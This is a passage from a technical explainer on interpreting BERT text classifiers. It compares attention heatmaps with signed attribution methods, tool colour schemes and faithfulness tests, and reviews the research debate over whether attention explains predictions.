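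Averaging the heads, taking their maximum or weighting by vector length can't restore the sign, because all three give only non-negative numbers. In one review, all seven scoring methods that Lopardo and colleagues compared gave "questionable" a large score, but only two gave it a negative one. One was LIME, which repeatedly removes random words from the text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The other was gradient times input, which multiplies each token's starting vector by the gradient of the output.

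A similar product can give attention a sign. Attention times gradient multiplies each weight by the rate at which the class score would change if that weight alone grew slightly:

α × ∂y/∂α

In the single-layer model, this gradient is s, so the product is exactly what the token adds to the score, .36 for "not" and −.15 for "good". In BERT, the product only approximates this contribution, because the later steps are not linear.

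### Colours in common tools

Tools that display signed scores use different colours for positive and negative values. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the model-analysis program Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), describes two palettes. Unsigned scores are shown on a purple scale, with darker shades for higher scores. Signed scores are shown on a scale from red for negative to green for positive. Captum, a library that computes attribution scores, also uses green for positive and red for negative.

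In SHAP, by contrast, red marks text that raises the model's output and blue marks text that lowers it. The Interpreto library also uses red for positive and blue for negative by default, but users can change the colours, according to its documentation (for-sight-ai, *Visualizations*). The neuron view in Vig's BertViz shows positive values in blue and negative ones in orange.

| Tool | Positive | Negative |
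|---|---|---|
| LIT | green | red |
| Captum | green | red |
| SHAP | red | blue |
| Interpreto | red | blue |
| BertViz, neuron view | blue | orange |

Someone who moves from Captum to SHAP without checking the legend will give every red word the wrong sign. A regular SHAP user might also read the dark blue behind "good" in the attention heatmap as strong evidence against the label, even though that heatmap is unsigned. LIT's purple avoids this problem within LIT because neither end of its signed scale is purple.

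BertViz uses blue and orange differently from the other colour pairs, to show the signs of the components of query and key vectors and of the products of those components. An orange product lowers the raw score between two tokens, but softmax then turns the total score into a positive attention weight, so orange doesn't mean that a word opposes a label.

Captum's code also treats positive and negative scores unequally. It limits each score s to the range −1 to 1, then sets the lightness of the background as a percentage:

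- Positive scores: lightness = 100 − 50s
- Negative scores: lightness = 100 − 40|s|

The code drops any decimals from the amount it subtracts. A score of 1 gets a lightness of 50%, while a score of −1 gets 60%. Scores of −.80 and +.64 both get a lightness of 68%.

Green appears much lighter on a screen than red at the same lightness percentage, so the unequal formula is not in itself evidence of a bias towards positive words. By the standard formula for screen luminance, where white is 1, Captum's strongest green is about .53 and its strongest red about .23. The red would be about .17 if its lightness were also 50%. The unequal formula therefore narrows the gap, although the strongest red still looks darker than the strongest green.

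With the deletion scores from the film review, Captum would give "not" a clear green background with a lightness of 60%. The background of "good" would have a lightness of 99%, which is almost impossible to tell from white. This accurately reflects that "good" changes the probability by only .03, and is much more accurate than the attention heatmap.

Captum's legend could still confuse people reading a sentiment classifier's heatmap. It labels green "Positive" and red "Negative", referring to the sign of the score. In the film review, "not" would be green, so readers could mistake it for a word with positive sentiment.

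### Positive for which class?

A signed score always refers to one class. According to LIT's tutorial, removing a token with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in that class, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and switching the class that the scores refer to reverses every sign.

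| Class explained | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | "Not" in LIT or Captum | "Not" in SHAP or Interpreto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | +.80 | −.03 | green | red |
| Positive | −.80 | +.03 | red | blue |

The word "not" can be green, red or blue even when the model and the text stay the same. A red "not" can even mean the same thing in two tools, if one explains the negative class and the other explains the positive class.

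The class being explained is commonly the predicted class, the true class or a fixed class such as positive sentiment. SHAP's film review example uses a fixed class. It explains the logit of the positive class, which is the logarithm of the odds that the review is positive, so red means "more positive" whatever label the model predicts.

One of those reviews seems to praise a television comedy about school life, but its logit is −3.7. This gives a probability of about 2% for positive, so the predicted label is negative. One long passage has a score of +1.3 and appears in red. It opposes the predicted label but supports what is probably the true one. If SHAP had explained the predicted class instead, the passage would have been blue.

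Explaining the predicted class helps show why the model chose it. Explaining the true class is more useful after a mistake, because it shows which words lowered the model's score for the right answer. Captum's text display has separate columns for the true label, the predicted label and the label the scores explain, so readers can tell which class the colours refer to.

If a heatmap isn't labelled with the class its scores refer to, readers may have to work it out from the words. One example in LIT's tutorial uses variations on "a sometimes tedious film". LIME gives "sometimes" a positive score before "tedious" and a negative one before "exciting". It gives "often" a negative score before "tedious" and a strongly positive one before "exciting". All four signs make sense if the scores refer to positive sentiment, because "sometimes" softens the next word and "often" strengthens it. But in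 another example, the tutorial treats a positive score as support for a negative label.

The exact reversal holds for probabilities and for the log-odds that SHAP uses. It need not hold for the raw scores that a BERT classifier computes for each class before softmax, because a word can raise both scores. If a word adds 1.0 to the negative score and 1.4 to the positive score, a heatmap of the negative class would colour it as support, even though the word makes the negative label less likely.

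*DecompX* (2023) presents a method for BERT-style models that gives each input token a signed score for each class. It splits each vector into the parts that come from each input token and carries those parts through all the layers and the classification head. The tokens' scores for a class add up to the model's score for that class. Subtracting a token's score for one class from its score for another shows which of the two classes the token favours.

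### Three or more classes

With three classes, a word that supports the predicted label may support another label even more. Suppose that a classifier chooses between negative, neutral and positive, and that a review contains the word "surprising":

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with "surprising" | .50 | .30 | .20 |
| Probability without it | .40 | .55 | .05 |
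| Deletion score | +.10 | −.25 | +.15 |

The word "surprising" mainly counts against the neutral class. A heatmap for the predicted class, negative, would show the word as support, and a heatmap for the positive class would show it as stronger support.

The differences between class scores show that "surprising" favours negative over neutral by .10 − (−.25) = .35, but positive over negative by only .15 − .10 = .05. *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (2018) used such differences to study a convolutional text classifier, an older type of network that scans short stretches of text. Removing the features with the largest differences should lower the first class's probability and raise the second's.

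A negative score is just as ambiguous, because it shows that a word lowers the probability of the class but not which other classes become more likely. A separate heatmap for each class helps. Interpreto can produce these, and its documentation includes an example that scores the sentence "Love and hate are two sides of the same coin" for six classes.

### The faithfulness violation test

Signed scores can also have the wrong sign. In LIT's tutorial, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps from a neutral input to the real text, gives positive scores to "actress" and "her" in a negative film review. LIME gives both words small negative scores. Replacing them with "actor" and "his" hardly changed the prediction, so neither sign was reliable.

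Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the most prominent highlight has the wrong sign. For each text, they took the token x* whose score w(x*) is furthest from zero, deleted it and measured ΔC, the fall in the probability of the predicted class. The explanation fails the test if w(x*) × ΔC is negative. In the film review, "good" has the largest attention weight, .357 after rescaling. Deleting it raises the probability by .03, so ΔC is −.03, the product is negative and the heatmap fails. If "not" had had the largest weight, ΔC would have been .80 and the heatmap would have passed.

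Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, replacing it with a mask token, and zeroing the attention to it. The table shows the share of violations on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about images (VQA).

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .31 | .28 | .40 |
| Attention × gradient | .02 | .03 | .06 |
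| Attention × sign of gradient | .16 | .18 | .27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | .15 | .07 | .25 |

The word with the most attention counted against the prediction in more than a quarter of cases. Multiplying attention by the gradient nearly eliminated this problem. In one Yelp review that the model classified as negative, the attention heatmap coloured both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as supporting the prediction.

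Liu and colleagues conclude from the third row that identifying polarity matters, since adding only the sign removes many violations. But in the last row, multiplying by the size of the gradient removes at least as many, even though it leaves every score positive. It can do this only by changing which word scores highest. On AG News, choosing a better word removed considerably more violations than adding the sign did.

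The text models were LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and convolutional networks with an added attention layer, not BERT. The study also tested two Transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, but only on questions about images. On these, attention had an average violation ratio of .454, barely better than the .468 for random scores. Attention times gradient had a ratio of .287, and a version that combines all the layers had a ratio of .212. Signed scores did not guarantee a low ratio, since integrated gradients, which also have signs, had a ratio of .419.

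Results on the simpler models therefore probably overstate how well attention times gradient would work on BERT. When Liu and colleagues added more layers to the LSTMs and convolutional networks, violations increased for almost every method. BERT-base has twelve layers, so the Transformer results may be a better guide to its behaviour, even though they come from a different task.

The test also counts only the direction of the change, which could inflate all these ratios. A fall of .001 counts the same as a fall of .80, and a rise of .001 counts as a violation. Removing one word from a long review may barely change the prediction, and the sign of such a tiny change could be close to random. The violation in the film review is one of these tiny changes. Ignoring changes below some threshold would show how often highlights seriously mislead.

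### Signs in BERT classifiers

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) later tested explanations of BERT text classifiers without removing words. It joined texts from different classes into one input, such as a sports story followed by a technology story. For each class, it computed scores and measured the percentage of positive attribution that fell within the matching text, then averaged the percentages over the classes. A perfect explanation of "sports" would place all its positive scores in the sports story.

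| Method, on fine-tuned BERT | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gradient times input | 45.4 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| LIME | 80.3 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| Shapley value sampling | 82.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| *DecompX* | 84.5 | 63.3 | 66.8 |

(IMDB contains film reviews. Shapley value sampling adds the tokens in many random orders and averages the effect of each.)

Attention scored exactly 50 on all three datasets, and again with DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Attention weights are the same whichever class one asks about, so the scores for the two classes always average 50. For example, if 70% of the weight falls on the sports story, attention scores 70 for "sports" and 30 for "technology".

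Wang and colleagues found that gradient times input, which gives signed scores that depend on the class, did slightly worse than attention. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that a signed score can be wrong about direction, and it is a reason to prefer DecompX or a deletion-based method for a BERT classifier.

The test is easier than ordinary use. Wang and colleagues selected texts that the model classified correctly with at least 75% confidence, and two stories on different topics are easier to separate than "not" and "good" in one sentence. The test counts only positive scores, so a method could do well even if its negative scores were meaningless. The paper's own B-cos models had the highest results on AG News and HateXplain. These are modified versions of BERT with their own training, so their explanations don't apply to an ordinary BERT classifier.

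### A separate heatmap for each class

Another approach shows polarity without negative colours, by drawing one heatmap of the supporting words for each class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, developed a method of this kind. It passes the score of a chosen class back through the network, much as BiLRP does with sentence vectors, and this gives every attention weight a relevance R. The method multiplies R by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, replaces negative products with zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix for the residual connection:

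Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching cells, and ⁺ means keeping only positive values. The method then multiplies the matrices of all the layers, as in attention rollout, and takes the [CLS] row without the special tokens. Its heatmaps for "negative" and "positive" can differ, unlike rollout's, because both R and the gradient depend on the class.

A single heatmap from this method still doesn't show which words count against the class. A pale word may count against it or have no effect, and the reader needs the other class's heatmap to find out which. Because the method discards negative products at each layer, the scores also no longer add up to the model's output.

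Chefer and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base fine-tuned on long film reviews. The 10 to 80 tokens it ranked highest matched human rationales better than those chosen by attention, rollout and the other methods they compared, which supports its plausibility. The evidence that the text heatmaps separate the classes comes from a handful of examples.

Those examples include a failure of Grad-CAM, which Chefer and colleagues adapted to text by weighting the last layer's attention heads with gradients. When they used it to find the evidence for a positive label in a negative review of a monster film, it highlighted the critic's complaints, which supported the negative label. They call this sign reversal and report that it happened often.

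Scoring highlights against human rationales can fail to reveal this sort of error, and the error can even raise the score. Another method in the comparison, partial LRP, produced nearly the same heatmap for both classes and highlighted favourable and unfavourable words from the same sentence. Chefer and colleagues note that this raised its score, because the people who marked the rationales tended to mark whole sentences.

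Polarity also makes it harder to merge word pieces. In the same review, BERT's tokenizer split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two pieces supported opposite labels. Suppose their scores for the negative class are −.30 and +.50. Adding them gives the word a score of +.20, while keeping only the score furthest from zero gives +.50. If the scores were −.40 and +.40, the sum would be zero, and "joyless" would be white, like a word the model had ignored.

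## Testing whether highlighted words drive the prediction

The film review's attention heatmap ranks "good" above "not", although the deletion test shows that "not" decides the label. This example is a single invented sentence, so it can't show how common such mismatches are. Researchers have been measuring how often they occur since 2019, and the argument over the results is usually called the "attention is not explanation" dispute, after the paper that started it.

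### Different heatmaps, same output

The main model in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The attention layer gives each position one weight, and the model classifies the text from the weighted sum of the LSTM's output vectors. Because the model doesn't have multiple attention heads or layers to merge, its heatmap avoids most of the choices that complicate a BERT heatmap.

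They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They used Kendall's τ to compare the weights with gradients and with a single-word deletion test. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives averages for four of the datasets, with a range where the two classes differ. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately, so no vector contains information about its neighbours.

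| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and deletion | Separate words: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | .38–.40 | .33–.34 | .69 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | .37 | .30–.31 | .65–.66 |
| News topics (AG News) | .35–.42 | .32–.35 | .75–.77 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | .08–.13 | .05–.14 | .65–.66 |

A τ of .37 means that the rankings agree on about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The last column suggests that one cause of the weak agreement is the LSTM mixing the words together, since attention weights are a much better guide when each vector represents one word.

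In their second test, Jain and Wallace checked whether a different heatmap would have led to a different prediction. They kept the LSTM's vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times per text. In many texts the output barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They then searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original set while keeping the output within .01 of its original value.

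In one negative review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the probability of a positive label was .01 with both. In two other pairs of heatmaps printed in the paper, the outputs differed by .005 for an SST review and .004 for an IMDB review. The two heatmaps in each pair would lead a reader to explain the same prediction differently.

The one clear exception was when the model decided that a hospital record mentioned diabetes. In those cases, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are almost enough to determine the answer. Attention may therefore be more trustworthy for tasks that depend on a few telltale words than for tasks like sentiment classification, where the evidence is spread through the text.

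### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. This leaves the text intact, so it tests the vectors that enter the attention layer, and each vector may already combine information from several words. They call this test the lowest standard attention could be expected to meet.

Their main models were hierarchical, with one attention layer for the words in each sentence and another for the sentences. The tests manipulated the sentence layer. In four datasets with five or ten classes, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted label in 9% to 14% of texts, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. This is some support for attention, because the top sentence usually mattered more than a random one. But the model still predicted the same label about nine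 times in ten when the top sentence was removed.

Redundancy is one reason why removing a single item may not change the label. If three sentences in a question all mention football, the model can still label the question "sports" without any one of them. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items, from the highest weight down, until the label changed. If a ranking puts the items that matter first, few removals should be needed. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight.

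Removing words in order of attention weight changed the label after fewer removals than a random order did, but often after more than a gradient order did. In ten of the 16 recurrent and convolutional models, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models with one attention layer over hundreds of words, the label often stayed the same until a large share of the words had been removed, including many with tiny weights. A heatmap of those texts would have coloured a few words strongly and left most of the relevant ones nearly white.

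Again, the results depended on how much the model had mixed the words beforehand. Labels changed sooner in convolutional models, which mix only nearby words, and sooner still in models with no mixing. In models with no mixing, attention ranked words about as well as gradients, or better.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative heatmaps. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, and had never shown that a trained model would produce the new ones. An IMDB review averages 179 tokens and there is only one output number to preserve, so it is unsurprising that some other set of weights preserves it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, so attention might still provide *an* explanation.

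"Attention is not not Explanation" used the same kind of LSTM and first tested whether it needed attention at all. Giving every word the same weight lowered F1 from .964 to .960 on AG News and from .902 to .879 on IMDB, but from .775 to .706 on the diabetes task. The AG News classifier hardly uses attention, so if shuffling its heatmap leaves the output unchanged, that reveals little about attention in general. This supports attention as a mechanism more than it supports the heatmap, which would still be misleading for that classifier.

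Next, they trained a complete LSTM as an adversary to copy the original model's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This was harder than changing weights by hand, but it worked. On IMDB, one adversary had an F1 of .906, and its outputs differed from the original's by .014 on average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' attention weights was .405, where 0 means identical weights and the maximum is about .69.

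In their last test, they passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this model too. The table shows F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple model | SST | IMDB | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | .812 | .863 | .404 | .873 |
| Learned by the simple model | .817 | .888 | .699 | .920 |
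| From the original LSTM | .824 | .905 | .753 | .931 |
| From an adversarial LSTM | .592 | .700 | .503 | .932 |

The original weights helped on every task, while the adversary's weights were harmful on two and much less useful on a third. This is good evidence that trained attention weights highlight words that predict the label. It is weaker evidence that the weights are faithful, because a word can be informative about sentiment without being the reason for this LSTM's decision. The adversarial LSTM, for example, classified reviews well while placing its attention on words that were little use to another model.

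The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that very different heatmaps can accompany nearly the same predictions, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone seeking the one true explanation in attention weights. But they rejected the stronger conclusion that the weights are arbitrary.

### When explanation methods disagree

Jain and Wallace's correlation test has a weakness that Wiegreffe and Pinter did not pursue. If attention and gradients rank the words differently, the gradients could be wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither of their comparison measures, gradients and deletion, was a ground truth. They pointed out that the two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, but two methods can also agree because they share a flaw.

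Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, raised this objection more generally and questioned whether any explanation method should be the standard for judging the others. They compared several methods on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, and in most cases none of them agreed. Agreement was particularly low for DistilBERT and for tasks with two input texts. Each method would fail the correlation test if the others were used as the standard. They concluded that rank correlation doesn't measure the quality of an explanation, and recommended testing specific properties instead.

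*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that explanation methods also disagreed about models trained on tables of data, such as records of loan applicants, and suggested that the methods may disagree more as models become more complex.

A disagreement also doesn't have to mean that one method is wrong, because they may be measuring different things. Lopardo and colleagues showed this for their single-layer model, in which each token adds its attention weight α, times the score s that the output step gives it, to the output y. With one head, they proved that the gradient of y with respect to token t's starting vector is

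αₜ × [w + (sₜ − y) k / √d]

Here w is the direction in which changing the token's vector raises its score s, k is the direction in which changing it attracts more attention, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The second term appears because changing the token also changes its share of the attention. A larger share raises the output only if the token's score is above the current output. The whole expression is proportional to αₜ, which partly explains why gradients and attention correlate at all.

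LIME measures what happens when the token disappears, which here means that an "unknown" token takes its place. For the same model, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately

1.5 × (αₜsₜ − αᵤsᵤ)

where u stands for the unknown token at that position. In the film review, "not" added .36 to the score for the negative class and "good" added −.15. If an unknown token would add .02 in either place, the coefficients are .51 and about −.26. Attention gives .12 and .15, which reverses the order and loses the sign.

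The gradient result is exact for this model, but the LIME result assumes that the words are all different, that the text is long but much shorter than the model's maximum input, and that the value vectors and attention scores stay within fixed bounds. It also assumes that LIME draws many samples and uses settings close to its defaults. In experiments, the formula still matched LIME well on texts of a few dozen tokens with some repeated words.

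These theorems prove that attention leaves out the effect of the output step, which gradients and LIME both include. If s is 0, a token has no influence on the prediction through its value vector, however dark it is in the heatmap. The theorems don't prove that gradients or LIME are faithful for BERT, because the model they analyze has no residual connections or feed-forward networks, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up over several layers.

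### From recurrent networks to BERT

The early dispute was mostly about models that few people would train today. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) lists the architectures used in the studies that followed, and only nine of the 22 studies that name one include a Transformer. Results from the older models can't be assumed to apply to BERT, because an LSTM classifier of this kind uses one set of attention weights to directly form the vector it classifies, while BERT-base has 144 attention matrices and residual connections that carry information around all of them.

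In the LSTM experiments, attention became less informative about individual words as the model mixed them more before the attention layer. This is a warning for BERT, which mixes words at every layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at its own position in pre-trained BERT-base. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own input token at 30% of positions.

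Most of the original tokens can still be identified from the last layer's vectors, however. A simple linear transformation, followed by a search for the nearest match in the same input, recovered 93% of them. The vector at "good" is therefore usually recognisable as belonging to "good", even though it was shaped mostly by other tokens. A dark cell in a last-layer heatmap identifies a position much more reliably than the source of the information at that position.

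### Can different weights give exactly the same output?

Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights by searching for them. Brunner and colleagues proved that such weights always exist for an attention head in BERT when the text is long enough.

Take a text of 200 tokens. One row of the attention matrix is a list of 200 weights, a. Let T be the matrix with one row per token, containing its value vector after the head's output transformation. The head's output at that position is aT. Value vectors in BERT-base have 64 components, so T can have at most 64 independent rows, whatever the length of the text. Changing the weights by a list of amounts δ leaves the output the same whenever

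δT = 0

This equation puts at most 64 independent conditions on 200 numbers, so at least 200 − 64 = 136 independent directions of change have no effect. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the changes must sum to 0. This extra condition leaves at least 135 directions.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. In the smallest example, three tokens have value vectors that are single numbers, 1, 2 and 3. The weights (.3, .4, .3) give an output of .3 + .8 + .9 = 2. The weights (.1, .8, .1), which would make the middle token darkest on a heatmap, also give 2, as do (.5, 0, .5), which would leave it white. Later parts of the model would receive the same number in all three cases, so the prediction would be the same.

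Weights can't be negative either, which limits the alternatives. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so the weights can always move a small distance in any of the 135 directions, but they may not be able to move far. If the three weights were (.98, .01, .01), the only alternatives would lie between (.985, 0, .015) and (.97, .03, 0), and all of these would look the same in a heatmap. The more a head concentrates on one token, the less its weights can usually change. The proof therefore guarantees that other weights exist, but not that they would produce a visibly different heatmap.

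*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) added a restriction that the proof had missed. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, which also have 64 components, so it can't produce every possible matrix of attention scores. This rules out some of the alternative weights that the proof allowed. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof implied, but still not unique.

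The argument implies that part of the pattern in a long text's heatmap may have no effect on the output, even though BERT did compute those weights. It doesn't apply to the film review or to most single sentences, because the weights are normally unique for texts of up to 64 tokens.

Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting that part and displaying the rest, which they call effective attention. In BERT-base, its correlation with the raw weights fell as texts grew beyond 64 tokens, and the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared. But effective attention is no easier to read. In the three-token example, all the alternatives have the same effective weights, about (.14, .29, .43). The third token now has the highest weight because its value vector is the longest, although it never had a higher weight than the first in any of the original rows. Effective weights can also be negative.

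### Retraining with another random seed

The adversarial LSTM was built to have misleading attention, but Bogaert and colleagues studied how much heatmaps vary when nobody is trying to change them. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model closely related to BERT, 200 times to separate news reports from opinion pieces. They used the same 8,000 training articles each time and changed only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the new output layer, the order of the articles and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training.

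Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6% across all the models and from 95.4% to 96.6% among the 100 most accurate. The second difference is too small to be statistically significant on 1,000 test articles, so there would be no good reason to choose one of those 100 models over another.

The models' explanations were much less alike. Bogaert and colleagues applied Chefer and colleagues' relevance method, which combines attention with gradients, to two short news texts. They measured how closely the explanations agreed between models that gave the same label, on a scale where 0 means random explanations and 1 means identical ones.

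| Models | Accuracy | Agreement, text 1 | Agreement, text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6% | .15 | .39 |
| 100 most accurate | 95.4–96.6% | .15 | .42 |
| 50 most accurate | 95.7–96.6% | .18 | .47 |

For one political news item, the heatmaps from two seeds highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the heatmap from a third highlighted the nouns for political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three models labelled the item correctly. A researcher who had trained only one of them might have concluded that BERT-style models recognise news by its punctuation or by its subject matter, depending on the seed.

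This variation doesn't prove that the heatmaps are unfaithful, because models that start from different seeds may really rely on different words. The explanation method could also be unstable. The study doesn't separate these possibilities, but a deletion test on each model would help. Its agreement figures come from only two texts and concern relevance scores, so raw attention could vary more or less. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTMs, attention was quite stable across eight seeds for SST but fairly arbitrary for records without diabetes.

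A company that wants to know why its classifier rejected a message can ignore models trained with other seeds, because they played no part in the decision. But a linguist studying which words distinguish news from opinion needs heatmaps from many models, since the explanations vary widely between seeds. Bogaert and colleagues recommend showing this variation, for example with a box plot of each token's scores across models. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as the proportion of adjectives. It gave the same explanation every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

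### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comparing explanations with one another can't settle which of them is faithful to a given model, so researchers return to the model's output. DeYoung and colleagues call the fall in probability in a deletion test comprehensiveness. They pair it with a second measure, sufficiency, which keeps the highlighted words r and removes the rest of the text x:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

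Here m is again the probability of the predicted class.

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on those words. Its sufficiency should be low, despite the name, because a value near 0 means that the highlighted words alone produce almost the original probability.

Suppose the classifier gives the film review these probabilities of being negative, against .90 for the full text:

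| Highlighted words | Without them | Comprehensiveness | With only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | .93 | −.03 | .05 | .85 |
| not | .10 | .80 | .70 | .20 |
| not, good | .55 | .35 | .88 | .02 |

"Good", the darkest word in the attention heatmap, scores poorly on both measures. The other two rows show why both measures are needed. "Not good" summarizes the evidence best and has the best sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is lower than that of "not" alone, because deleting both words leaves a neutral fragment, while deleting only "not" makes the text positive.

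Redundancy can distort comprehensiveness too. If a review called a film "dull" and "boring", and either word were enough for a negative label, deleting only one would have almost no effect, so each would seem irrelevant. Deleting both would show that the prediction depends on them, which is why researchers usually remove groups of words of several sizes.

### The trouble with deleting words

With both measures, as with single-word deletion, a fall in probability may reflect the broken text as well as the lost evidence. This problem can be worse in sufficiency tests, because they may leave only two or three disconnected words from a page of text. The classifier was trained on complete reviews, and that training doesn't determine how it should handle fragments.

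The result also depends on what replaces the word. Deleting a word shifts all later words to new positions, while a mask token keeps the positions but inserts something that ordinary fine-tuning texts don't contain. In the LIME formula, a word's coefficient is its contribution minus that of its replacement, so the word looks irrelevant if the replacement contributes as much as it did.

A random-word baseline helps to separate the effect of losing the highlighted words from the effect of losing any words. Suppose that removing the three darkest words lowers the probability by .30, and that removing three random words lowers it by .25 on average. Most of the fall then comes from missing text in general, and only .05 comes from losing the highlighted words in particular. The comparison is fairer if the random words resemble the highlighted ones, because losing three nouns damages a sentence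 more than losing three articles does. Serrano and Smith followed the same logic when they used randomly chosen attention weights for comparison. They also rescaled the remaining weights so that the summed vector wouldn't shrink in a way the model had never encountered.

Another approach is to remove the highlighted words from the training texts as well, train a new classifier on what is left and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new classifier is trained on texts with gaps, a fall must come from lost information. But it may learn to use words that the original ignored. If "dull" and "boring" always occur together, a retrained model can use "boring" even if the original depended entirely on "dull". Retraining therefore tests whether the highlighted words carry information about the label, much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple model, and provides less evidence about how the original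 classifier works.

Researchers can also mask random words throughout the original fine-tuning, so that the classifier gets used to missing words, and then run deletion tests on that same classifier. They have to add the masks before anyone relies on the model, because adding them later would produce a different one. Either kind of retraining should use several seeds, because the seed alone could change accuracy by a point or two.

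### Where the evidence stands

The most direct recent evidence for fine-tuned BERT classifiers is a 2025 test by Wang and colleagues on joined texts, in which raw attention did not distinguish between the classes. The test avoids broken sentences, and it rules out raw attention as an explanation of why BERT chose one label over another. It does not show whether attention can identify the words that matter to the decision, whichever label they favour.

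The evidence suggests that a word's attention weight is only weakly and unreliably related to its influence on the prediction. In the recurrent models, ranking words by attention usually beats ranking them at random, but this advantage tends to shrink as models mix information across words more deeply. It almost vanished in the two Transformers that Liu and colleagues tested. Some heatmaps may still be accurate, but their accuracy has to be established for the model and task at hand.

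Whether attention reflects a layer's importance can depend on the kind of data. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) reports an experiment on a detector of fake voices in which six groups of acoustic features attend to 13 layers of a speech model. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step and measured how much the error rate rose. For recordings played back to fool the system, removing layers that received more attention tended to raise the error rate more, with a correlation of .62. For synthetic voices, the correlation was −.28, which is hard to distinguish from no relation with only 13 layers.

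The attention map was almost perfectly stable when Won recalculated it on resampled data, with a rank correlation of .99. Its stability therefore did not show whether it was faithful, and passing a check on one kind of input did not guarantee passing on the other. Similarly, a BERT classifier's heatmaps could pass a test on film reviews but mislead a developer who then used them to explain decisions about customer complaints.

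## How readers misjudge highlighted words

Readers have to judge each word's importance from its colour, even when a heatmap passes a deletion test on the right kind of text. If two words have the same shade but readers think one mattered more, the heatmap has misled them even though its scores are right.

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether this happens. They recruited 50 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each person 150 short sentences from English reviews, supposedly the input to a sentiment classifier. Each word's background ranged from white for a score of 0 to pure red for a score of 1. For one randomly chosen word per sentence, participants answered the question "How important (1-7) do you think the word [...] was to the model?" The analysis used 7,442 of the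 7,500 ratings.

The scores were random, not produced by a classifier, and each participant saw different ones. With real scores, readers might rate a word like "disappointing" highly either because it is long or because its score is high. Random scores don't depend on word length, so if readers rate long words higher than short words of the same shade, the difference must come from the readers.

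### From ratings to distortions

Schuff and colleagues fitted a generalized additive mixed model to the ratings, because a given shade of red has no correct rating against which to count mistakes. The model predicts each rating from the word's colour and from properties that ought to be irrelevant, such as its length. It fits a curve for each property and adds the curves' values to get a hidden importance score. Six cut-off points divide the range of scores into the seven ratings. For example, a score between 3.29 and 5.15 gives a rating of 4, and one between 5.15 and 7.10 gives a 5.

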